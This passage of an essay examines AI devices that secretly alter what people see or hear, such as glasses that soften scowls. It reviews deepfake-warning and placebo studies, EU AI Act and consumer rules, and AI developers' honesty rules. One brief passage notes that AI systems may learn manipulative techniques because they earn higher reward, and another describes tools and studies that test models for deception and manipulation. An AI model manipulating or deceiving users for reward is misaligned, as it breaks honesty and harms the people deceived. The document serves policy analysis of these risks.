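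Some participants presumably didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who were warned and agreed that the video was fake. About half of them still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty: 28 of 52 in the first experiment, 21 of 47 in the second and 15 of 30 in the third. The third experiment used a different fake video, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

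The generic warning lowered people's ratings of Carter's guilt for both the fake video and the real one, but it didn't make them more likely to think the fake video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings because they may cause general cynicism. For the same reason, a notice that "some faces may be altered" could make a user doubt real smiles without helping her find the altered ones.

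These results have a serious weakness, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. John Carter doesn't exist, so some participants may have judged him as they would a character in a crime film. Viewers know that an actor is reading lines and still conclude that the character did it. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

Spearing and colleagues used much larger groups in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. After reading about a hit-and-run accident, most participants saw a deepfake of a witness who accused a local politician of being the driver. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence on judgments of guilt but did not eliminate it. Even when a voiceover also described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, the video had about half the influence it had when the witness was a respected doctor and there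 was no warning. This warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so it was reasonable to remain a little suspicious of the politician, though perhaps not that much.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike having a gap in their account of an event. Participants who dismissed the accusation didn't know who had been driving, so they may have relied on the only name they had. The woman in the scowl case would be in a similar position. If she learns that a face is false, she still doesn't know what the man really looked like, and the neutral expression is the only one she has seen.

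### Placebos that patients know about

Some people welcome an influence that still works after it has been disclosed. In trials of open-label placebos, people take pills they know contain no active ingredient. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. On average, people who took open-label placebos did better than those who didn't by 0.35 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. The effect was larger in patients than in healthy people.

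The self-reported benefit had an effect size of 0.39. For objective measures, such as physiological readings, the effect was 0.09, which could easily be chance. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better out of politeness or hope. But *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress*, a later trial with people preparing for an exam, reports a change in a stress hormone, so it is still unclear whether the benefit is limited to self-reports.

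In a German trial, Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) gave 58 people with migraine two openly labelled placebo pills a day for three months on top of their usual care, while 62 others had usual care alone (*Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine*). The placebo group didn't have significantly fewer headache days. But they reported that pain interfered less with their lives, and 46.6 percent felt better overall, compared with 24.2 percent of the others.

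In most of these trials, researchers told patients not only that the pill was inert but also that placebo effects are powerful and that the body responds automatically. The effect was 0.38 in trials with this kind of encouragement and 0.11 in the few without it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If encouragement does matter, the explanation is part of the treatment, and it may be wrong to say that the effect survives disclosure.

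Scowl glasses might comfort an anxious woman in the same way, even if she knows what they do. The placebo trials give less reason to hope that she would become better at judging strangers, and none of them involved altered faces.

### Knowing without discounting

In Emmons and colleagues' model, the ideal human knows the assistant's policy and gives altered evidence exactly the weight it deserves. Many people in the deepfake experiments seem not to have done this, since they leaned towards "guilty" even though they knew the confession was fake. This is somewhat like the Müller-Lyer lines, which still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Belief isn't quite like that illusion, because people can reject what they see, but rejecting it completely appears to be hard.

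Some influence can survive disclosure, but a rough calculation suggests that if the brother were completely honest with his sister, the glasses would barely improve her view of strangers. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the fake confession raised the guilt rating above the control group's by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with a specific one, so a little over a third of its influence remained. Suppose the same share remained for the glasses, which is only a guess. His sister's belief that a stranger is hostile would be 0.40 if she discounted the faces completely and 0.16 if she trusted them completely, so it would end up at about 0.31. That is hardly better than the 0.33 she reaches by seeing real faces, and she could no longer tell hostile strangers from friendly ones.

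As with the secret glasses, the error could also build up from day to day until her belief fell below the true rate. Her brother's honesty would only slow this down.

### Acceptable, or merely known?

Suppose the woman understands her glasses, can reveal any face with a tap, and still thinks better of strangers than her evidence warrants. Her brother could argue that nobody is wronging her, since he has hidden nothing, she can stop at any time, and she presumably keeps the glasses on because she likes what they do. Bovens sees little to object to when people set up nudges for themselves, as a dieter does by putting carrots at the front of the fridge, or choose a partner who does it for them. A requirement that every influence disappear once people know about it would also be odd, because it would rule out open-label placebos, as well as good arguments, which still persuade people who know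 that the speaker wants to persuade them.

The opposing argument is that knowing about an influence isn't the same as controlling it. Bovens adds in a footnote that the dieter who freely rearranges the fridge still picks the carrots because of where they are, which is no reason to eat them. The father whose guilt trip keeps his daughter from visiting New York also acts openly. Disclosure may even make matters worse by shifting blame to the user, since a company can answer any complaint by saying the user knew. Andreas Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes a related objection, that nudges are too inconspicuous for proper individual and democratic control. A notice answers that objection only if people can act on what they learn from it.

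The influence can also harm someone who never agreed to it. In a two-country experiment reported by PsyPost, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even though viewers largely recognized the fakes.

Both arguments seem right about different cases. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the user, once she knows about the influence, would want any remaining effect to continue. A worker who finds SoftVoice soothing wants to stay soothed, and a migraine patient wants the placebo to keep working. Someone trying to decide whether an official took a bribe wants a fake confession to have no effect on her judgment, so any remaining influence is a failure by her own standards.

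The woman with the glasses may want to keep the calm without the unfounded confidence about the man walking behind her, but the same neutral face produces both. Better disclosure won't separate them, but changing when the glasses alter faces might. The glasses could soften scowls on a crowded train, where she has few decisions to make about anyone, and leave every face alone when she walks home at night.

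## What laws and AI developers' rules require

If the glasses in the scowl case were on sale in the European Union, secretly altering the woman's view of strangers would not by itself violate the EU's main ban on AI manipulation. That ban requires significant harm, and her brother meant to help her. Disclosure and consumer protection rules don't require significant harm, but they mostly apply to businesses rather than relatives.

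### The EU ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2, 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* split the article into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
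2. The system uses one of the three kinds of technique.
3. The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. Regulators have had little time to apply it, because the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2, 2026, according to a separate Commission review.

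The scowl glasses clearly use a listed technique. The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, and a redrawn face fits that description. Glasses that only brighten neutral faces might also count, because the guidelines list misdirection, or drawing someone's attention to one thing so that they overlook another, as a subliminal technique. The guidelines also give an example of "sensory manipulation", in which background sounds or images change a user's mood, such as by making them more anxious.

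The Act doesn't require manipulation to be intentional, although philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or because those techniques earn a higher reward. Glasses could therefore break the law if they learned to redraw scowls because doing so kept anxious users wearing the glasses longer, even if nobody at the company had noticed. Incidental manipulative behaviour is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. A company that trained its glasses only to increase hours of wear and never compared real faces with displayed ones would struggle to qualify for this exemption.

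Distorted behaviour is harder to establish. If the woman changed her mind about strangers but behaved exactly as before, she would have made no decision for the ban to cover. In the earlier example, however, the glasses stop her from crossing the road to avoid strangers.

Under the Commission's account, a person making an informed decision needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and the possible effects of the AI system on their own behaviour. The woman doesn't know that the system is affecting her at all, so her brother would have a weak defence if he argued that the glasses don't impair her decisions because they make her judgements of strangers more accurate overall. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, a test borrowed from consumer law, but they can consider a particular individual if the manipulation is highly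 personalised.

A case against the glasses would most likely fail on the harm condition. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To decide whether harm is significant, regulators consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises or temporary discomfort usually aren't enough. The ban is mainly meant to protect autonomy, but losing some autonomy isn't in itself significant harm, so the woman can't meet this condition just by showing that someone deceived her.

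She would have a stronger case if the glasses put her in danger. On the earlier figures, glasses that softened every scowl would hide the scowls of eight million hostile strangers a day from a million wearers. Serious injuries would become likely even if only a tiny fraction of those strangers attacked someone who could otherwise have avoided them. A manufacturer could remove most of this risk by leaving hostile faces unaltered. It could then keep the rest of its alteration policy secret, probably without breaking Article 5(1)(a).

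A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. A severe anxiety disorder might count as a disability. The ban doesn't require an impaired decision, but the system must still exploit the vulnerability and be likely to cause significant harm, so the ban wouldn't cover glasses that really helped.

### Persuasion, consent and therapy

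The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which they describe as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to decide. They state that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

Two of their examples concern software that reads customers' emotions. A company is persuading if it uses the software openly to give better support, and manipulating if it uses it secretly to offer higher prices when a customer is most likely to pay. Because the examples differ in both secrecy and benefit to the customer, they don't show how to classify a company that secretly reads emotions to give better support. The scowl case also combines secrecy with benefit.

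Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary for lawyers, lists free and informed consent among the features of lawful persuasion, along with transparency and compliance with other laws. But the ban also covers techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so glasses that still misled a fully informed wearer could break the law if they were likely to cause her significant harm.

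*Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, states that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment such as psychological therapy. The treatment must follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example by having the explicit consent of the patient or their legal representative.

A therapist could probably prescribe scowl glasses on this basis to a patient who had agreed. A brother with good intentions isn't providing medical treatment, and neither is a company that advertises its glasses for "wellbeing". The reference to legal representatives matters more in dementia care. If a nursing home replaced its sham bus stop with one that appeared only in residents' glasses, a relative with legal authority might be able to consent for a resident who no longer could. That consent would help protect the home under Article 5, though doctors and carers would still have to decide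 whether the deception met their professional standards.

The brother's simplest defence is that the Act's duties for people who use AI don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this exemption and give the example of somebody who makes deepfakes of members of their own household. The manufacturer still has duties when it sells the glasses, including a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse. It ought to foresee that some customers will configure the glasses for somebody else.

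### What people have to be told

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure regardless of harm. It has applied since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Lawmakers gave companies until December 2, 2026 to add the required machine-readable marks if their content-generating systems were already on the market. The European Commission's guidelines on the article aren't binding, but they include examples that closely resemble SoftVoice and the scowl glasses.

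One duty is to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. It applies only to two-way exchanges, such as a conversation with a chatbot, so it doesn't cover a filter that just changes what someone sees or hears. The guidelines also exclude translation tools and software that helps customer service staff communicate.

Companies that supply systems for generating or altering content must also mark the output so that other software can detect the alteration. The guidelines explicitly include augmented and virtual reality. But a mark that only software can read wouldn't help the woman as she looks at a face. The company can also omit the mark from live content that nobody records or passes on, if marking isn't technically feasible and the people who see the content know that AI has generated or altered it.

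To qualify for the exemption, a manufacturer must disclose the alteration, but a notice at the start of each session is enough. The manufacturer could simply state that AI alters some of what the wearer sees. It wouldn't have to disclose that the glasses soften scowls, who chose that policy or why, or which faces were altered.

Minor edits don't need a mark. The Commission's test is whether a change affects the meaning, style or intent of the content.

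| Usually minor | Usually substantial |
|---|---|
| Reducing noise to make sound clearer | Generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Blurring or pixelating faces | Replacing or substantially changing a face |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing an object or person in a way that changes the meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |

Redrawing a scowl would probably count as a substantial change because it alters what the face conveys, even though it affects only a small part of the picture. The treatment of blurring is more questionable, since Köbis and colleagues found that blurring can make people less generous. A translation app that turned a landlord's threat into a polite request shouldn't qualify for the exception for translations, because it would have changed the meaning.

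Businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must label them in a way people can notice without special tools. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered content that resembles real people, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can be a deepfake even if the user doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The Commission gives the example of a radio broadcast with adjusted volume and less background noise, which isn't a deepfake as long as the software changes neither the speakers' words nor their way of speaking.

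SoftVoice doesn't change the words, but it changes how they are spoken. In the EU, a call centre that installed it secretly might therefore be playing unlabelled deepfakes to its staff. Whether something counts as a deepfake also depends on how likely people are to think it is real, and workers who know about the software are less likely to mistake the softened voice for the real one. A clear message at login would be safer than a line in the employment contract, because notices that are easy to overlook don't meet the guidelines.

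These labels are for the people who see or hear the content, so the call centre wouldn't have to give callers one. It would have to inform callers if the software counted as emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as the voice. It is unclear whether SoftVoice does this when it adjusts pitch and intensity. The function that warns abusive callers seems closer to emotion recognition if it relies on how angry they sound. The Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, but this is presumably meant to protect employees, and SoftVoice analyses customers.

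The speed-dating researchers probably wouldn't have had to notify participants under the Act, which excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Research ethics and data protection rules still apply to such systems. A dating company that secretly altered its customers' smiles in the same way couldn't rely on the exclusion.

### A ban that depends on consent

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban does not require proof of harm. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, it took effect on December 2, 2026, and the consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit.

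The rule matters for headsets that can change how bystanders look. It covers companies that sell a system for producing such images, and companies whose system foreseeably and repeatably produces them because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A headset that let its wearer see strangers undressed would fall under it even if the wearer saved nothing and the strangers never found out. Private users are generally outside the Act, so most of the protection comes from the company's duty.

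The ban is deliberately narrow. It excludes cartoonish pictures and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so it might not have covered the workshop participants who wanted people around them turned "nude color". It also doesn't cover an alteration that softens someone's scowl. But it shows that lawmakers can protect a bystander without asking whether each alteration caused significant harm.

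### Consumer law

EU consumer law can cover a secret alteration that benefits the customer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars businesses from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, whether by statement or omission. A regulator must show that the practice was likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made, but doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered or changed their behaviour. The EU's highest court has also held that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it badly.

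A company that sold scowl glasses as ordinary smart glasses would probably break this law, because most buyers would want to know that the glasses change faces. The law does little for the woman if the company told her brother everything, because he was the buyer.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update these rules. According to *The Digital Fairness Act*, an overview by the law firm AKD, an official review found that existing consumer law doesn't properly address deceptive or addictive design, or personalised practices that exploit vulnerabilities. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, promised a proposal before the end of the year. Rules on addictive design could matter for glasses that redraw faces to keep people wearing them. They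 would help the brother less, unless the law also protected people using a product that someone else bought and configured.

### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Selling glasses that alter perception in helpful ways would probably not be unfair, but it could be deceptive if the seller hid what the glasses did.

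A Texas law specifically about manipulation by AI, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. It is much narrower than the EU ban.

China gives more protection to the person whose face or voice is altered. Under its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to inform that person and get their separate consent. The rules also require conspicuous labels on altered voices, faces and realistic virtual scenes that could mislead the public. The consent requirement suits edited videos better than glasses, since a wearer can't ask every stranger on a busy street for permission. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires businesses to label realistic AI-generated content. Japan, where SoftVoice operates, passed a general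 AI law in 2025 that sets no penalties for companies.

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It mainly concerns devices that measure or influence the nervous system directly, whereas scowl glasses change only the light that reaches the eyes. But it also addresses other data that can reveal a person's mental state, so it would be relevant if the glasses tracked the woman's eye movements to judge how frightened she was.

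### What AI developers ask of their models

Some of the rules AI companies have written for their own models are stricter than the law about well-meant deception. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through white lies or true statements that create false impressions. It should also not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. One warning sign in the constitution is that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

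The brother's plan fails that test because it depends on his sister not knowing. If Claude chose which faces to redraw for her, it would be deceiving her, and a good motive wouldn't excuse it. The rules are less clear if the brother only asks Claude to write the software. The constitution's honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere assertions, so Claude would have to weigh the likely harms and benefits of helping, including whether the affected person had consented.

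OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a rule against lying that covers both false statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. In the versions published in 2025, a user could explicitly waive that rule, but a developer building a product on the model could not. This distinction suits altered perception well, because the woman could ask to be misled but a manufacturer couldn't make that choice for her. It is harder to apply to the brother, because the model might treat whoever configured the glasses as the user.

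Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a danger from very capable models. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra precautions. The manipulation level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Glasses that make one woman less afraid are far below that threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left the matter to its Model Spec and usage policies.

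The companies check compliance mostly by testing conversations. In Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in 2025, one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI has collected difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each part of the Model Spec. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, finance or health with a model. They found that how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

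That finding is a problem for anyone who plans to inspect altered faces one at a time, because glasses could change very few faces and still have a large effect, or change hundreds that the wearer ignores. A suitable test would compare the real and displayed scenes and also measure what wearers believed and did after weeks of use, which none of these three methods does.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules can affect sensory alteration when one of their general-purpose models writes the software, as when OpenAI's model refused the "nude color" request at the headset workshop. They don't apply to a specialised filter that another company has trained, such as SoftVoice, which SoftBank built from its own recordings.

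### The three cases compared

The table treats each alteration as if it took place in the EU. The last column treats it as if Claude or an OpenAI model had chosen it, though neither did in the real cases. Several answers are predictions because regulators and courts have not yet settled how the rules apply to such devices.

| Case | Ban on harmful manipulation | Disclosure under Article 50 | EU consumer law | Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules |
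|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftVoice, with the workers' knowledge | Not banned | Clear notice to workers is the safe course; callers need notice if the software infers emotions | Probably not relevant | Probably allowed |
| Secret smile changes in the speed-dating study | Probably excluded as research | Probably excluded as research | Probably not relevant | Conflict with both |
| The same changes by a dating company | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Label required | Probably a misleading omission | Conflict with both |
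| Scowl glasses, set up secretly by the brother | Brother exempt; manufacturer liable only if significant harm is likely | Brother exempt; manufacturer must mark the output or make sure that wearers know | Little help if he knew what he was buying | Conflict with Anthropic's; OpenAI's depend on who counts as the user |
| Scowl glasses with a policy the manufacturer keeps secret | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Mark required | Probably a misleading omission | Conflict with both |

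A notice to the wearer at the start of each session would change the manufacturer's position more than the brother's. It would tell the woman that something was altering her view even if her brother had said nothing, but she would miss it if he started the session before handing her the glasses. Under the Commission's guidelines, each new person exposed to AI content needs to be informed, so a careful manufacturer would show the notice whenever somebody put the glasses on.

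### When a secret alteration does no harm

An alteration can thus be secret and change someone's decisions without falling under the EU's ban on manipulation, provided it isn't likely to cause significant harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes a passage of the Commission's guidelines under which such systems are in principle outside the ban. Consumer law and Article 50 cover many of the remaining cases when a business is responsible, but they don't cover a private person who buys the glasses, understands them and secretly sets them up for someone else.

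One reason for leaving this gap is that relatives and friends constantly influence each other, and few people would want a regulator to investigate a sister who hides the biscuits or a friend who chooses only cheerful cafés. Another is that the harm condition prevents very large fines for trivial cases, such as an undisclosed noise filter.

But the condition makes enforcement awkward. Anyone affected by a banned system can complain to a national authority, but a person who doesn't know about an alteration has no reason to. Someone who chose the alteration is usually the only one who can judge whether it does harm, but is also the most likely to think it doesn't.

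In *Manipulation* (2025), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, he warns that a general legal right could be too vague and cover too much, and suggests starting with bans on particular practices. Secretly altering another adult's sensory input could be one of those practices. It is much easier to define than manipulation, since a court could compare what was in front of the person with what the device displayed.

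Another proposal builds on the right to mental integrity, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises alongside physical integrity, though the right's scope is uncertain. Ienca and Andorno (2017), who proposed new human rights in response to neurotechnology, would count something as a violation only if it directly manipulates neural signals, lacks consent and causes harm. The glasses work through the eyes and may do no harm, so they might meet only the condition about consent. Bublitz and Merkel, in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), similarly distinguish interventions that act directly on the brain from those that a person perceives through the senses, and think the latter generally deserve more tolerance. That makes sense for arguments and advertisements, which people can see and assess, but less sense for glasses that alter the perceptions a person would use to assess them.

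Some researchers have proposed more specific rights over what people perceive. Rosenberg argues that wearers will often forget about their devices, and has called for a right to "experiential authenticity", under which promotional people and objects in virtual and augmented worlds would have to look and sound distinct from everything else. This would expose a virtual passer-by whose shirt advertises a bar, but it wouldn't cover a softened scowl, because the scowl promotes nothing. Mei and colleagues would give bystanders the final say, which would protect the strangers more than the woman.

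A right designed to protect the wearer of a device would require the wearer's informed agreement before anyone altered what they saw or heard, even if the alteration did them good. It would need exceptions for emergencies and for people who can't consent. It would also have to let people agree to a general policy, because redirected walking would otherwise be impossible. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to enforce the right within families, but they could avoid most of that difficulty by requiring manufacturers to obtain agreement from the wearer instead of the buyer.
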